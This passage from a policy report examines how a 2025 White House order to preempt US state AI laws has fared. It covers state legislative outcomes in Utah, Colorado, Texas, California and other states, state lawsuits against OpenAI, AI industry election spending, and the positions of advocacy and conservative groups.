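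David Dunmoyer of the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation told Roll Call that some Texas lawmakers wanted to "pause and wait and see" what happened with the order. They lost nothing by waiting, because the legislature had no regular session in 2026. Dunmoyer also worried that Texas might have to choose between its AI law and connecting rural homes to the internet. The state had approval for $1.27 billion to build networks, but the order's condition covers only the money left over after construction. A state that believes its construction money is at risk may concede more than the order could force it to.

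Colorado legislators had postponed their AI law before Trump signed the order, and a working group was already negotiating changes. They later replaced the law, the only one Trump had named, in what looks like the administration's biggest success. But Loren Furman, who runs the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and represented industry in the talks, said in February that she had not seen "a lot of attention paid" to the order. The governor and the attorney general also had their own doubts about the law. The lawsuit from xAI and the Justice Department is unlikely to have been the main cause of the change, but it may have made an agreement more urgent, because the department joined the case less than three weeks before the final vote.

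New York also weakened its law on frontier developers, but it did so because of Governor Hochul's own objections.

| State | Outcome | Evidence of federal influence | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Frontier bill failed | Strong: a written objection days before the House set the bill aside | Some legislators feared for the local AI industry |
| Florida | DeSantis's bill stalled in the House | Some: the speaker shared the White House's view | He may have held that view already |
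| Texas | Lawmakers waited | Some: they wanted to see what the order would do | No regular session in 2026 |
| Colorado | Narrower law replaced the 2024 act | Weak: the federal lawsuit came late in the process | Earlier talks, business opposition and officials' doubts |
| New York | Narrower version of the RAISE Act | None known | The governor's objections |
| Illinois | New law with yearly audits | None: the sponsor dismissed the threat | |
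| Minnesota | New ban on "nudify" tools | None before the law passed | |
| California | Several groups of new laws | None: Newsom criticised Trump while signing them | |

Since the order, all three states that Trump complained about at the signing have kept or added to their AI laws. The votes in Illinois and Minnesota were almost unanimous, so Republican legislators there supported the bills too. Curi cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of more than 600 AI bills in 47 states, up 24 percent from the year before. MultiState's total of 1,208 for 2025 comes from a much broader count, so the difference between the two totals is not evidence of a decline.

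The threat therefore seems to have worked best on Republican legislators who had not yet passed an AI law. In Democratic-led states, it may even have helped the bills' supporters, because defying Trump is popular with voters there.

Industry money may deter state legislators more than the threat of a Justice Department lawsuit. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the groups behind SB 53, told Roll Call that she saw technology executives as the greater obstacle to new laws in California. She said they had put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into political committees that try to defeat candidates. Olle campaigns for these laws and is not neutral, but a well-funded election opponent threatens a legislator more immediately than a lawsuit against the state does.

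### State lawsuits against AI companies

States can act against AI companies without passing new AI laws. On June 1, 2026, Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In mid-November, after the year's hacking incidents, California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI. He alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

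The federal government would find it harder to stop lawsuits that states bring under their existing general laws. The main bills in Congress would let states keep enforcing those laws, and a long-standing consumer protection statute does not create the patchwork of AI rules that Trump complains about. But these lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong, and judges have to apply old statutes to conduct the drafters never considered. In their September letter, the attorneys general said they were already trying to hold AI developers accountable under existing state laws, but that federal oversight was "urgently needed to prevent future disasters".

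### AI companies and investors

Large AI companies mostly want one national standard. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have called for national rules instead of fifty sets of state ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

Some in the AI industry have spent heavily on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The Next Web reported that Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025 and supports candidates who favour uniform federal regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates from both parties who support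 AI safeguards. Public First's wider network has pledged $50 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two California laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026, according to Curi, who described the state as largely aligned with the companies it regulates. The two companies disagreed over a Massachusetts Senate bill that would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backed the bill, while OpenAI preferred a narrower version.

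A company can consistently support both a national standard and a strict state law, especially if it expects Congress to copy the state law. Large developers also have commercial reasons to accept rules that they already follow and that would cost smaller rivals more. xAI, by contrast, has challenged state laws in court. The Justice Department has been supporting xAI, which disagrees with two of its largest competitors about state regulation.

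### Advocacy groups and conservatives

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the White House plan was a "hodgepodge" of faulty legal theories and would mostly fail to stop states from regulating AI. Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital rights group in Texas, expected the administration to use funding threats mainly against Democratic states and to settle any disagreement with Texas by talking.

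Supporters of preemption have often asked for something more limited than the White House has. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, several groups asked Congress to override certain state laws for a limited time. They argued that a time limit would establish federal leadership without setting permanent rules before anyone fully understands the technology. Because Congress would have to pass a statute, their plan avoids the main legal objection to the December order. States would still lose those laws while Congress worked on a longer-term plan.

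Some safety groups care less about which government writes the rules. AVERI, an auditing institute that praised the federal FRONTIER Act in July, urged Newsom in November to call a special session or use his existing powers to act on his panel's recommendations. The recommendations included independent checks on developers, which the federal bill would largely remove from state control.

Conservatives disagree about preemption. Some, such as the Florida House speaker, think the federal government should take the lead. Others see the order as a violation of states' rights. Fiefia supports a national framework but thinks it should come from Congress. He said defending states' rights was especially important when a fellow Republican was president, because it showed the principle was not partisan. Dunmoyer reported "a lot of disappointment" in Texas, where some people felt the order punished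 states for taking the initiative. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, defended the Utah bill as a measured one that created no new agency and gave private lawyers no new right to sue.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, opposed the 2025 moratorium. He and others on the populist right distrust large technology companies and see preemption as a favour to them. Their opposition matters more to the White House than the ACLU's because they speak to voters Trump needs.

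Some politicians on the left want the federal government to do far more than any state has. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a federal ban on artificial superintelligence, a pause in the development of advanced AI and a new federal department to oversee the technology (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

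Public opinion does little to help the administration. Olle cited a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of respondents favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The question, as Roll Call quoted it, did not mention whether the states or the federal government should make those rules, so supporters of a strong national standard and supporters of state laws could have given the same answer.
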